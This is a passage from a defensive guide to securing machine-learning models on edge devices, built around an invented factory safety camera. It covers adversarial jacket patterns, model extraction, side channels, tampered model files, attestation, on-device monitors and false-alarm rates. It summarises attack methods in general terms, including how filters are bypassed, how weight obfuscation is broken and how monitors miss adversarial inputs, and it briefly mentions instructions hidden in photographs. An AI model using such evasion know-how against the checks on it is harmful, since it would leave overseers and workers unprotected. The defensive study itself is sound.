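None of the six systems is a small embedded device. The satellite comes closest because the model runs on board, but the attacker in that test controls infected user terminals on the ground and never touches the satellite's hardware. All four variants of model extraction in the attack list also rely on queries rather than access to the hardware. The questionnaire asks whether the attacker can observe computing time or energy use, but the attacks that rely on these measurements slow the model down or poison its training. No listed attack recovers weights from power use or electromagnetic radiation, and the list omits fault injection.

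The table shows how the method would treat five threats to the invented camera.

| Threat | Closest entry in the attack list | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern made without the model | Evasion with a substitute model | The success rate comes from other models |
| Pattern made from a copied model | Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The score is zero unless the developers state that the attacker already has this knowledge |
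| Replaced model file | Poisoning of the model's parameters | Published rates do not show whether the camera would accept the file |
| Weights recovered from radiation | None | The threat does not appear in the ranking |
| Tape over the lens | None that fits | The attacker needs neither queries nor a substitute model |

The zero in the second row comes from a rule that removes attacks that the software classes as impossible. A similar rule removes attacks that need the model's scores if the product reveals only decisions. Both rules make sense for a service on a company's own server, but they can be wrong for a device, since Coqueret and colleagues recovered the hidden scores of a model on a microcontroller from the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The camera's developers would have to complete the questionnaire at least twice, once for a worker with no copy of the model and once for an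 attacker who has extracted it. They would then need another method, such as TARA, to estimate the effort of the extraction.

Attack graphs can represent such a sequence. They record which steps an attacker must complete before others become possible, so one graph can show stealing the model as a step toward the pattern. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World Machine Learning* (2023) extends MulVAL, a tool that generates these graphs, to cover attacks on machine learning systems in use. A graph would still need a realistic estimate for each step.

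### Calculating losses in money

*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) calculates financial losses instead of a score. Its software repeatedly draws the likelihood and cost of an attack from specified ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses. For a ransomware attack on a machine learning system, the average simulated loss was about $1.6 million a year, and rare outcomes were far more expensive.

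A dollar figure helps a product owner compare a risk with the price of a precaution, but the average loss can be misleading. A 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year has the same average as a certain loss of $100,000, though only the first might bankrupt a small manufacturer. For the invented camera, the company would also have to put a price on a lost hand. The likelihood of an attack with a patterned jacket would be little more than a guess, because few such attacks are on record, and running the simulation thousands of times would not improve it.

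### Questions instead of formulas

The OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide from the software security organisation OWASP, provides questions for identifying the relevant threats and leaves the assessor to rate them. The questions cover who trains the model and who runs it, whether it makes judgements (such as whether an email is spam), whether the training data is sensitive, and whether the model is valuable intellectual property. For the hypothetical camera, the relevant threats would be evasion, poisoning during development, manipulation of the installed model and several forms of theft. Prompt injection would not apply because the camera has no language model.

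The next step in the guide is to consider what an attacker would gain. A spammer benefits if a filter misses his email. A patient who photographs a rash for a diagnosis normally gains nothing from a wrong answer, unless he is seeking compensation from a restaurant by claiming its food caused the rash. In *FRAME*, developers choose an attacker but answer no question about his motive. For the camera, the motive is fairly clear for a worker under pressure to produce more, but much less clear for a visitor.

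After that, the assessor estimates likelihood and impact and plots the risk on a heat map, a grid with the most serious risks in one corner. The guide has no points or formulas for this step, so two assessors could place the same threat in different parts of the grid. The lack of a numerical score also makes people unlikely to mistake the result for a measurement.

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote similar questions for security reviews at Microsoft. They wanted security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap, to be able to discuss threats together. One question is "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others are whether the model returns raw confidence scores, what a missed detection would cause, and whether anyone would notice wrong outputs that trigger no error message. The last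 is especially useful for the invented camera, because when it misses a worker, its records show an empty cell.

The guidance also gives most types of attack a fixed severity but no likelihood. It rates making a model return a particular wrong answer as "critical", but lowering its confidence in the correct answer as only "important". This distinction is misleading for the camera, because an attacker who lowers the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.45 pushes it below the threshold and hides the person. The same document classifies any scenario that could physically harm users as a catastrophic risk, and the manufacturer should give that rule priority over the "important" label.

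Records of real incidents could replace some of these estimates. OWASP (2026) checked its list of the ten main risks for language model applications against thousands of incidents and used those incidents to set priorities. Device manufacturers have no comparable collection of incidents involving adversarial inputs.

### Stating the attacker's budget

The experts who judged *FRAME* suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a monitored system may detect an attacker who makes thousands of them. The question alone would not let the software select the success rates that fit the answer, because the researchers' database records each attack's type, target and success rate, but not how many queries it used.

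This omission affects every calculation that uses a single success rate. For example, Coqueret and colleagues attacked the same digit recogniser in two ways, one using a substitute model and the other using radiation measurements, and an average of the two results would not describe either attacker.

Oesch and colleagues demand that every claim come with the attacker's budget, which avoids this problem. They also call for common tests that report how faithfully an attacker can recover a model, how often attacks succeed, how much effort they take and how much overhead the defence adds. The attacker in such a test should know about the defence and adapt to it. Researchers should also specify what the defence prevents, because a model that nobody can extract may still be easy to imitate through queries or to mislead with a pattern.

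An assessment of the hypothetical camera could use the claim that an expert with one captured camera, a standard computer and three months of work found no pattern that hides its wearer for a complete walk through the cell more than 1% of the time. The manufacturer can enter the three months, the expertise and the equipment directly in TARA's table, whereas "the detector resists printed patterns" would be too vague to use.

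The claim also determines how much testing is necessary. If a pattern works on 1% of walks and the walks are independent, a tester needs 299 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Three failed attempts rule out only success rates above 63% at the same level of confidence. Wang and colleagues drove past each sign three times for each combination, so even their tests on real cars could easily have missed attacks that work some of the time.

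A camera maker can run 299 test walks more easily than a car maker can run 299 test drives, and the result would be more useful than any average from the literature. Published attacks are still useful for choosing which patterns to try first. A test result applies only to the version tested, so the manufacturer has to repeat the walks if an update changes the camera's 8-bit model or its threshold. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends recording the data, the assumed attacker, the model version, the configuration and the operating conditions with every result.

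## Which precautions follow from which risk?

A manufacturer can treat a rated risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by giving up whatever causes it, which for the invented camera would mean running the robot arm slowly all the time. It can reduce the risk by making the attack harder or the harm smaller. It can share the risk, for example through insurance, or retain it and accept the possible loss. Sharing suits the theft of the model better than an injury, because an insurance payout cannot restore a crushed hand.

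To decide quickly where to begin, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests that an organisation first sort its edge AI systems into three tiers: safety-critical, business-critical and operational. The organisation then answers four questions about one real device, which the guidance calls the "1 device" exercise. The hypothetical camera belongs in the safety-critical tier.

| Question | Answer for the invented camera |
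|---|---|
| What does the device decide by itself? | Whether the arm slows |
| Which inputs influence the decision? | The video frame, the model file and the threshold |
| What happens if the device fails or someone compromises it? | The arm may hit a worker at full speed |
| What takes over if the AI stops working or nobody can trust it? | Nothing, in the first design |

The Centre recommends better detection, integrity checks and monitoring when the inputs are weak. It prioritizes safety mechanisms, separate networks and human override when the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak. The camera has both problems, but the last row matters more because the attacks with the patterned jackets, the replaced model file and the tape over the lens can injure someone only if nothing else slows the arm.

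### Running only approved software

Authenticated boot prevents a device from starting with altered software. A small program that the chip maker fixed in the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the application. The manufacturer signs the software with a private key that never leaves its premises. The device holds only the matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures.

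Updates go through the same signature check, but an attacker could still install an older signed version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the device stores a version number that can only increase and rejects any version below it.

The hypothetical camera checks its program this way but not its model file. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants manufacturers to sign models and configuration files too, and devices to verify them before loading. The camera's threshold should be in the signed package, since an intruder could otherwise raise it.

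Oesch and colleagues list authenticated boot and updates as a defence against profiles A2 (software control) and A3 (a captured device). These measures stop an intruder on the network from permanently installing a false model, but the intruder may still change the model in working memory until the next restart. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe IoTCloak, which can prevent this on some microcontrollers by using the chip's debugging hardware to catch any attempt to write to the memory that holds the model. An attacker who has captured the device may still use fault injection to skip the signature check. None of these checks detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the manufacturer signed it.

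Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey in which Huckelberry and colleagues found authenticated boot and locks on memory read-out practical even for devices as small as microcontrollers. Huckelberry and colleagues considered masking, obfuscation and even TLS, the usual encryption for network connections, too demanding. Their judgement on TLS is too sweeping, because many larger microcontrollers use it routinely.

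### Why protecting only some layers failed

A trusted execution environment can hold the key that decrypts the model and release it only after the device has shown that it is running approved software. However, running the whole model inside this protected area, which usually has no access to the graphics processor, can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

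Designers therefore tried to protect only the most sensitive part of the model and run the rest on the graphics processor. Li and colleagues sorted the designs published between 2018 and 2023 by which part each one protects: the early, middle or late layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear steps between layers. They then attacked one example of each kind.

Developers usually download a public model and continue training it on their own data rather than train one from scratch. The attacker exploits this by downloading a public model too, copying the unshielded layers from the device, and using public weights for the shielded ones. He then trains the result briefly on answers from the device, using fewer than 1% as many answers as there were training examples.

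Against these designs, the attack produced stolen copies 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the copy it produced against a fully shielded model. Against a model with no protection, the figure was 4.57. The weakest design therefore gave almost no protection, and the best gave not much more. Li and colleagues explain that private training changes weights throughout the network, so choosing which layers to shield afterwards cannot separate the secret part from the public one.

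TEESlice reverses the order. Developers leave the public model unchanged and attach additional pieces, which they train on the private data. Only these pieces contain anything secret, and only they run in the protected area. Developers start with large pieces and shrink them as far as possible without letting accuracy fall below a set limit. Li and colleagues report that this protects the model as well as shielding all of it, with about a tenth of the computation and no statistically detectable loss of accuracy.

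This stops attackers in profile A2, including those who control the operating system. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, so they do not claim that TEESlice protects against profile A3.

Another approach, which has a poor record, gives the accelerator disguised weights and removes the effect of the disguise inside the protected area. *ArrowCloak* was a response to an earlier successful attack, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it without querying the victim's model. One recovered model agreed with the original on 98.35% of its outputs. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) derives a systematic attack on the wider family of such disguises and proposes two additions to repair them. *Amulet* (2025) offers a proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, but the model takes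 up to 4.8 times as long to run as it does on an unprotected graphics processor.

A better solution is a chip that can place the accelerator under the protected area's control. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites TZ-LLM, which does this for language models on phones. It increased the wait for the first piece of text by between 5.2% and 28.3%, and the rest of the text took 1.3% to 4.9% longer. The manufacturer's choice of chip, made early in the design, can therefore matter more than the choice of layers.

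### Making measurements less useful

Masking protects against an attacker who measures power use or radiation. The device splits each secret number into random shares, calculates with each share separately and combines the results at the end:

w = w₁ + w₂ (mod 256)

For a weight of 77, the device might draw the random number 200 and use 133 as the other share, because 200 + 133 = 333, which leaves 77 after subtracting 256. It draws a new random number each time. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight, so the attacker can't find it by guessing a weight and comparing predictions with measurements. Multiplication is easy to split, since (w₁ + w₂)·x = w₁·x + w₂·x. A step such as "replace negative values with zero" is harder to split, because the sign depends on both shares.

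Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, built neural network circuits with masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. Masking multiplied the product of chip area and computing time by 4.7 to 5.4. The protection held for millions of power traces, but only against first-order attacks, which do not combine the leakage of several shares. Masking therefore stops some A3 attackers. A manufacturer that buys a finished accelerator cannot add it, because masking requires control over the circuit.

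Shuffling, which randomizes the order of operations, adds less overhead. Oesch and colleagues point out that researchers have recovered the random order from measurements, so the random-number generator needs as much protection as the model.

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that works on a finished chip, Google's Edge TPU. They train several versions of a layer that do the same job with different weights. The device picks one at random for each input, so the attacker's measurements combine signals from different weights. Their results are especially useful here because the Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit models.

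| 8-bit model | Accuracy | Time per input | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits, two versions of each layer | 96.6% → 97.2% | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 0.49 → 1.11 MB |
| Small network for colour photographs, two versions of each layer | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 1.13 → 2.33 MB |
| EfficientNet, three versions of the first two layers | 87.4% → 87.1% | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 5.46 → 5.69 MB |

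In the EfficientNet case, accuracy barely drops and memory use barely rises, because only two small layers exist in several versions. The main drawback is the delay, but at 62 milliseconds per frame, a camera could still process 16 frames a second.

To measure the leak, Kurian and colleagues compared recordings made with one fixed input and recordings made with random inputs:

t = (mean_fixed − mean_random) / √(variance_fixed/N_fixed + variance_random/N_random)

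The t-value measures how visible a leak is in the recordings, and a value above 4.5 counts as detectable. In the digit network, the peak t-value fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer but only from 155 to 152 in the first, where the input dominates the signal. In EfficientNet, it fell by 71.4% and 48.8% in the two protected layers. Because t grows with the square root of the number of recordings, an attacker would need about 12 and 4 times as many recordings, respectively, to see the leak as clearly as before. Recording took ten days in the *BarraCUDA* attack, so 12 times as many recordings would take about four months, if the comparison carries over from one chip to the other. The researchers did not try to extract weights from the protected model, so the real gain in protection could be larger or smaller.

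Some chips also erase their keys when they detect tampering. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger the tamper detection on purpose to switch off a heart monitor.

### Making a stolen copy less valuable

A manufacturer that expects a determined buyer to extract the model can try to make the copy less valuable. The simplest way is to encrypt the model file with a different key on each device, so that a file copied from one camera's storage won't run on another. This stops an A3 attacker who reads the flash memory, but not one who gets the decrypted weights from working memory or through side channels.

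Other schemes change the model so that it needs its own hardware to work. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which moves only 0.002% of the weights into trusted hardware. Without those weights, accuracy drops to 10%. Oesch and colleagues report that researchers recovered information about the key in a related scheme from the locked weights, the architecture and the model's output scores, without reading the key from the device. Someone who has captured a device can also query the model without breaking the lock.

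On phones, MMGuard binds a model to its app. According to Huang and colleagues, it adds an average of 449 milliseconds to startup and worked automatically for 37 of 43 apps. Its checks run in the app's own code, which an attacker can modify, so it mainly deters attackers with little time.

Giving each device a different model limits the damage after an attacker extracts one. Zhang and colleagues insert extra neurons and layers into a common model and alter its weights slightly for every copy. Across five attacks, adversarial images made on one copy failed against other copies in an average of 49.19% of cases. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 3.29%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a photo app, but lower accuracy could make the invented camera miss more people even when nobody is attacking it.

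Testing is the larger obstacle, because the manufacturer would have to repeat the 299 test walks for every version. A separate model for each of 5,000 cameras would require about 1.5 million walks. The manufacturer could instead use 20 versions, which would require 5,980 walks, but one captured camera would then expose 250 units completely and the rest partly. Using different models also doesn't protect against a programming error that all units share.

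### Training the model on misleading inputs

None of the precautions so far makes the detector harder to fool. Adversarial training attempts this during development. At each step, the developers search for the small change to a training image that increases the model's error most, and then adjust the weights to reduce that error:

minimise over the weights: average of max loss(f(x + ε), y), where ‖ε‖ ≤ r

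Here y is the correct answer and r is the largest change the developers consider. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished model is no larger or slower than before, which makes the method attractive for small devices.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls adversarial training the most effective defence for image models. Zhang and colleagues found that it still fails against an attacker who has an identical copy of the trained model. Training within the limit r leaves another gap, because r describes faint changes to the whole image, while a printed pattern can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Developers concerned about patterned jackets therefore have to include images of them in the training.

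Quantization offers little protection against evasion attacks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites experiments by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit models on edge hardware resisted some of these attacks better than their full-precision versions. But it objects that the experiments reused attacks designed for ordinary networks and ignored weaknesses specific to the hardware. The earlier tests by Bernhard and colleagues are another reason for caution.

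### Filtering the picture

An input filter looks for suspicious regions in a picture and removes them before the picture reaches the detector. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for edge devices. The filter divides the picture into overlapping 50-by-50-pixel squares and calculates how strongly each square's pixel values depend on those of its neighbours. Printed patterns stand out because their statistics are unusual. The filter selects the most unusual 1% of squares and simplifies them mathematically, keeping 85% to 90% of their information. This destroys much of the pattern but leaves ordinary content recognisable.

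In a test on pedestrian photographs, a printed pattern reduced the detector's score from 100% to 14.28%, and the filter restored it to 92.86%. These percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for cameras and robots, the filter took 1.384 seconds per picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this feasible for real-time use, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.2 metres in that time. Processing several pictures at once, as they suggest, would use the hardware more fully but would not shorten the wait for any one result.

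They assume an attacker who knows about the filter, but the patterns they tested came from existing attacks that did not take it into account. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did test attackers who know about the defence. It compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 types of pattern. The table shows four of the defences. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

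| Defence | Average precision under attack | Time per picture | Against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | – |
| SAC | 60.88 | 0.04 s | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 0.07 s | Clearly weakened |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 0.4 s | Fairly resistant |
| PAD | 76.12 | about 30 s | Largely unaffected |

An informed attacker can defeat both of the fast filters, and PAD, the most resistant one, is far too slow for a moving robot. PAD's resistance also may not last. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of calculating gradients through a large, complicated model, and attackers have found ways around that kind of obstacle before.

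PAD also did worse in photographs of real printed patterns than in the digital tests, because it sometimes misidentified people as patterns and removed them. On the hypothetical camera, such a filter could also cause the detector to miss a worker. In the physical tests, the detectors' average precision under attack rose from about 60 to about 85 as the camera moved farther away. Neither study gives results for 8-bit detectors.

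Training on more kinds of pattern improves some filters much more than others. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, its result against a type of pattern missing from the training data rose from 4.17 to 71.29. Another filter's result on the same patterns rose only from 18.29 to 22.36.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which guarantees the detection of certain objects while lowering performance on unmodified pictures by less than 1%. The proof assumes limits on the attacker's pattern, which an attacker can exceed by wearing a larger one. When Zheng and colleagues tested within those limits, DetectorGuard scored about 70, while the best filters without a proof scored above 85.

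### Adding another kind of sensor

A jacket pattern optimised to hide a person from a camera does not affect a pressure mat or a radar sensor. If two sensors miss a person with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures are independent, both miss the person with probability p₁ × p₂. For example, a camera that misses half of all people in patterned jackets and a mat that misses one person in a thousand would together miss one in two thousand people in such jackets.

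This holds only if either sensor can slow the arm alone. If software first merges both signals into one estimate, a confident "empty" from a camera that has been fooled could outweigh a weak signal from the mat. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also warns that an attacker can skew systems that combine uncertain data by biasing their inputs a little at a time. The sensors are also not independent if both signals pass through the same computer, because an intruder who controls it can suppress both. Letting either sensor slow the arm alone causes more false alarms, because one mistaken detection is enough to trigger it.

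### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Where AI acts on physical equipment without a safe fallback, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends independent hardware such as emergency stops or spring-return valves. A spring-return valve moves to its safe position when it loses power or its command signal, regardless of what the software has calculated.

An interlock applies the same idea to the robot cell. A light curtain, a row of parallel light beams across the entrance, could be wired directly to the arm's safety controller, so that its signal never passes through the camera or the factory network. When someone interrupts a beam, the arm slows, and it stays slow until a person outside checks that the cell is empty and presses a reset button.

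The manufacturer can also limit what the model's output may trigger. Instead of running fast unless the camera reports a person, the arm could run slowly unless the camera has reported an empty cell within the last fifth of a second. A crashed camera or a cut cable would then slow the arm. A camera with tape over its lens would still report an empty cell, so it could be set to send that report only when it detects marks painted on the floor. Similarly, a device with a language model could let the model propose opening a door but require the user to confirm it. An instruction hidden in a photograph could then produce an odd confirmation request but would not open the door by itself.

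Human override is necessary but slow. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants switches that work independently of the AI, regular tests of them, and operators who know when to distrust the system. If a robot arm moves at two metres per second and a worker needs one second to react, it travels two metres before he has pressed the button. Noticing that the arm has not slowed takes him more time, because he is busy with something else. An emergency stop can end an incident or prevent a second one, but it rarely prevents the first impact.

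### Precautions for the invented camera

The manufacturer can compare precautions by scoring them with the TARA point table. Suppose that adversarial training and a fast filter raise the time needed to design a pattern to more than six months (19 points). Suppose also that a signature on the model file and the threshold forces the intruder to spend up to six months finding another flaw (17 points).

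To bypass the light curtain, an attacker would have to tamper with its wiring. We assume that this would take a proficient electrician (3) with the cell's restricted wiring plan (3) up to a week (1). The cabinet is locked and the hall is busy, so the window of opportunity is difficult (10). The curtain constantly tests its wiring with short pulses, so the electrician would need a specialised device to imitate them (4). The scores add up to 21, which means low feasibility. Combined with a severe impact, this gives a risk of 3.

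In the table, the number before the slash is the risk from the first person to carry out the attack, and the number after it is the risk from someone who repeats a published attack. Each precaution is considered on its own.

| Threat | No precaution | More robust model | Signed model and threshold | Light curtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern made without the model | 3 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
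| Pattern made from a copied model | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Replaced model file | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Tape over the lens | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 |

The more robust model changes only one rating, because it makes a pattern harder to design but no harder to copy. The light curtain improves nearly every rating because attackers have to defeat it separately in each factory, whatever method they use against the camera. It is also easier to test, since a technician can interrupt every beam in a few minutes, whereas no series of test walks can include every possible pattern.

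The manufacturer should therefore require the light curtain, sign the model and the threshold, and add the check for the painted marks. Signing is worthwhile even with a curtain, because it costs little and stops an intruder from disabling the detector in many factories at once. Adversarial training is worth adding if the 8-bit model still finds as many people in ordinary clothes as it did without it. The fast filters discussed here give too little protection against an informed attacker, and the resistant ones take too long.

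With these precautions, the highest remaining safety risk is 3, and someone has to accept it explicitly. This rating assumes that the cabinet stays locked. If the factory leaves it open, the window of opportunity becomes easy, the sum falls from 21 to 12 and the risk returns to 5. Even with the cabinet locked, a worker in the cell can still be in danger, because a light curtain detects people who enter but not people who are already inside. If a colleague presses the reset button too early, the worker's safety depends on the camera again, and a pattern on his jacket could hide him from it.

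Limiting the arm's speed would reduce the harm in that case too. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. If tests showed that a blow at that speed could injure but not kill, the impact rating would fall from severe to major and the remaining risk from 3 to 2. Production would be slower on every shift, including those when nobody enters the cell.

A light curtain suits a fixed cell with one entrance. A delivery drone or a car has no such entrance, so its maker has to rely more on a robust model, other kinds of sensor, and limits on speed and movement. The curtain has a drawback even in the factory, because the arm slows for everyone who enters, including people who stay well away from it.

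Model theft remains a financial risk. The manufacturer can encrypt the model with a separate key for each camera and lock the debug port, both at little cost. Under the rule Breier and Hou propose, the rating stays at 4 until a test on production hardware shows that the lock holds. Masking would require the manufacturer to design its own chip, which is hard to justify for 5,000 cameras. Once the light curtain is in place, a copied model no longer leads directly to an injury, so the manufacturer could reasonably retain this risk or insure against it.

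## What has to happen once devices are in use?

Precautions can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the network software of three of the 5,000 cameras in the example and changes the detector in their working memory so that it never finds a person. The signed model file in storage stays intact. The light curtain still slows the arm when anyone enters, so nobody in the factory sees anything unusual. The manufacturer has to find and repair these three cameras without stopping the other 4,997.

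### Attestation and its limits

Attestation is evidence from a device that it is running approved software. The common architecture for it, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, separates the device that produces the evidence from the verifier that checks it and from whoever relies on the result. For the hypothetical camera, a check could work like this:

1. The manufacturer's server sends the camera a new random number.
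2. An isolated part of the camera's processor calculates hashes of the firmware, the model and the settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.
3. The isolated part signs the hashes and the random number with a key that the rest of the software cannot read.
4. The server checks the signature and the number, and compares the hashes with those of the approved versions.

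The random number prevents an intruder from resending an old answer. The isolation matters just as much. Oesch and colleagues point out that a hash from an untrusted application proves little, because an intruder who controls the application can send the approved value. They add that checking the main processor reveals nothing about an attached accelerator.

Even a sound check shows a device's state only at one moment. According to the RFC Editor's document, that state can change immediately after the device produces the evidence. The three altered cameras would pass any check that covers only the stored file. If checks also covered working memory, the intruder could try to restore the original model shortly before each one.

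Frequent checks at unpredictable points make that harder. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes such checks for language models on devices. A timer in the protected part of the processor regularly requests a check of randomly chosen layers while the model runs, and stops the program if no answer arrives in time. If an intruder had altered one of 32 layers and each round checked four, one round would miss the change 87.5% of the time, but the chance of missing it in all 20 of 20 rounds would be only 7%.

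A stronger method ties the evidence to each result. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for microcontrollers in which a protected program reads the sensor, runs the model and signs the answer. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a calculation that took 1,160.93 milliseconds without it. Signing took another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the model's running time, and accounts for nearly all the added delay. The three cameras could not produce valid proofs with an altered model. However, the paper excludes physical attacks such as fault injection, and a camera with tape over its lens would still produce a valid proof for a result showing nobody present.

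### Test inputs with known answers

A manufacturer can also send devices inputs with known answers and check for wrong replies. Oesch and colleagues consider these tests most important for detecting a backdoor that arrived in an official release, because attestation accepts such a model as approved. But a limited set of tests cannot rule out a trigger that nobody tried, and a compromised device may detect the tests and answer only those correctly.

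*VerIDeep* (2018) proposed detecting tampering with specially altered inputs, because a model's answers to them change after even small changes to the model. It expected attackers to have difficulty spotting these inputs. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, found that whoever runs a tampered model can recognise them if they know the method behind them. Once that happens, 221 ordinary inputs expose the tampering as reliably as 2,589 or more special ones. The 2026 study covered models hosted by outside companies, but an intruder who controls a device's software is in a similar position.

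Each ordinary entry into the robot cell can serve as a test of the cameras. Whenever someone interrupts the light curtain, the camera should report a person within a few seconds. If the arm's safety controller records both signals, the three altered cameras will produce a mismatch at the next entry. The intruder could avoid this only by letting the cameras detect everyone who enters, which would make them of little use to him. The comparison would also reveal a patterned jacket that prevents the camera from detecting its wearer. It would produce some false alarms, for instance when someone pushes a trolley through the beams without going in.

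### Which signals to collect

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants operators to monitor AI-specific signals as well as the usual logins, errors and network connections. The AI-specific signals include firmware and model hashes, attestation results, confidence scores, the number of inferences, and drift (a gradual change in the inputs or in the model's performance). Devices should sign their logs and store them until a connection is available. An unusual reading in any of these signals can also have a harmless cause.

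| Signal from the invented camera | Possible attack | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown model hash | Someone has installed a different model | The inventory does not yet list the latest update |
| No attestation result | An intruder is blocking the check | The factory's network is down |
| Lower confidence scores | Someone is trying out patterns | The lens is dirty, or staff have new work clothes |
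| Fewer detections per shift | Someone has altered the detector | Half the staff are on holiday |
| Sudden rise in the inference rate | Someone is querying the model in order to copy it | A technician is running a test |

The Centre recommends a separate baseline for each class of device. Failed integrity checks should trigger immediate action, while staff can review weaker anomalies later.

### What an on-device monitor detected

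In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) measured how well a small hardware monitor detects misbehaving models. For each picture, the monitor checks eight values, such as the picture's average brightness, the largest value in one of the model's inner layers, and the gap between the two highest scores. They used 50,000 pictures to learn the normal range of each value for each class. The monitor flags a picture if any value falls outside the range for the class the model chose.

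To imitate memory faults, researchers flipped random bits in an image classifier's weights and tested a monitor on 18 damaged versions. Eight versions had lost almost no accuracy, and the monitor flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their pictures, about the same as for the intact model (1.03%). The other ten had lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their pictures, averaging 88.1%. The 18 versions came from only three series in which each version kept the earlier faults, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent tests would.

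The monitor missed most adversarial inputs, flagging 16.1% of successful inputs from a strong gradient attack and 1.3% from the simplest attack, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. The results also provide little evidence about how the monitor would perform on an 8-bit model like the invented camera's. Even 500 random bit flips barely affected the researchers' 8-bit integer version, so there were no harmful cases for the monitor to detect. An attacker who chose the most damaging bits might do more harm, but the researchers did not test this.

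The monitor used about 7% of the logic on a small programmable chip and an estimated 151 milliwatts, and took two clock cycles per decision. That time excludes calculating the eight values, which the chip's ordinary processor did. These demands are modest for a device with a power supply, but 151 milliwatts is far too much for a sensor that has to run on 1 milliwatt.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per picture is too high for a camera, so Sateesan and Dushku's method raises an alarm only if the monitor flags at least two of three consecutive pictures. If false flags are independent, this happens by chance 0.032% of the time. A camera that continuously processes ten pictures a second would still raise about 270 false alarms a day. Requiring four flags out of six reduces the rate to one false alarm in 9.2 million pictures, or one every 11 days per camera. Across 5,000 cameras, that is still about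 470 a day. The real number would probably be higher, because consecutive pictures are similar and the monitor would tend to flag them together.

### How many alarms are false?

Suppose the manufacturer combines its signals better and gets a false alarm from only 1% of healthy cameras per day. Suppose also that the system detects 90% of compromised cameras. With three compromised cameras, the expected numbers for the first day are:

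false alarms = 4,997 × 0.01 ≈ 50

real alarms = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

share of real alarms = 2.7 / (50 + 2.7) ≈ 5%

About 19 out of 20 alarms are false, even though the system correctly classifies 99% of the healthy cameras. Over a month, the manufacturer would receive about 1,500 false alarms and find at most three compromised cameras.

If every alarm stopped a robot cell for two hours and each hour cost $500, the false alarms would cost $50,000 a day, or more than $18 million a year. The factories would probably switch the system off long before then. The US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that false alarms also distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. For other devices, a needless stop can cause injury. Oesch and colleagues give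 the examples of quarantining a healthy drone and interrupting a heart monitor.

The manufacturer can make false alarms less disruptive by having the first alarm only slow the arm and start a second check, such as a comparison with the light curtain's records. If this check confirms 2% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, about one false and 2.4 real alarms remain, so around 70% of the confirmed alarms are real. However, the two checks together miss 19% of the compromised cameras on the first day, compared with 10% for the first check alone.

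The location of the alarms also helps. A factory with 20 cameras would average one false alarm every five days. If the alarms were independent, five or more would happen on the same day only about once in 700,000 days, so such a cluster almost certainly has a common cause. That cause may be an intruder in the factory's network or new lighting.

### From confirmed alarm to repaired camera

Once an alarm is confirmed, the factory should first run the arm slowly to make the cell safe, because nobody can rely on the camera's "empty" reports. It can then disconnect the camera from the network. Before anyone restarts the camera, a technician should save its logs and, if possible, the contents of its working memory. A restart would remove the altered detector but also the best evidence of how the intruder got in. At Verkada, investigators could not tell what the first intruder had taken because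 the logs were poor.

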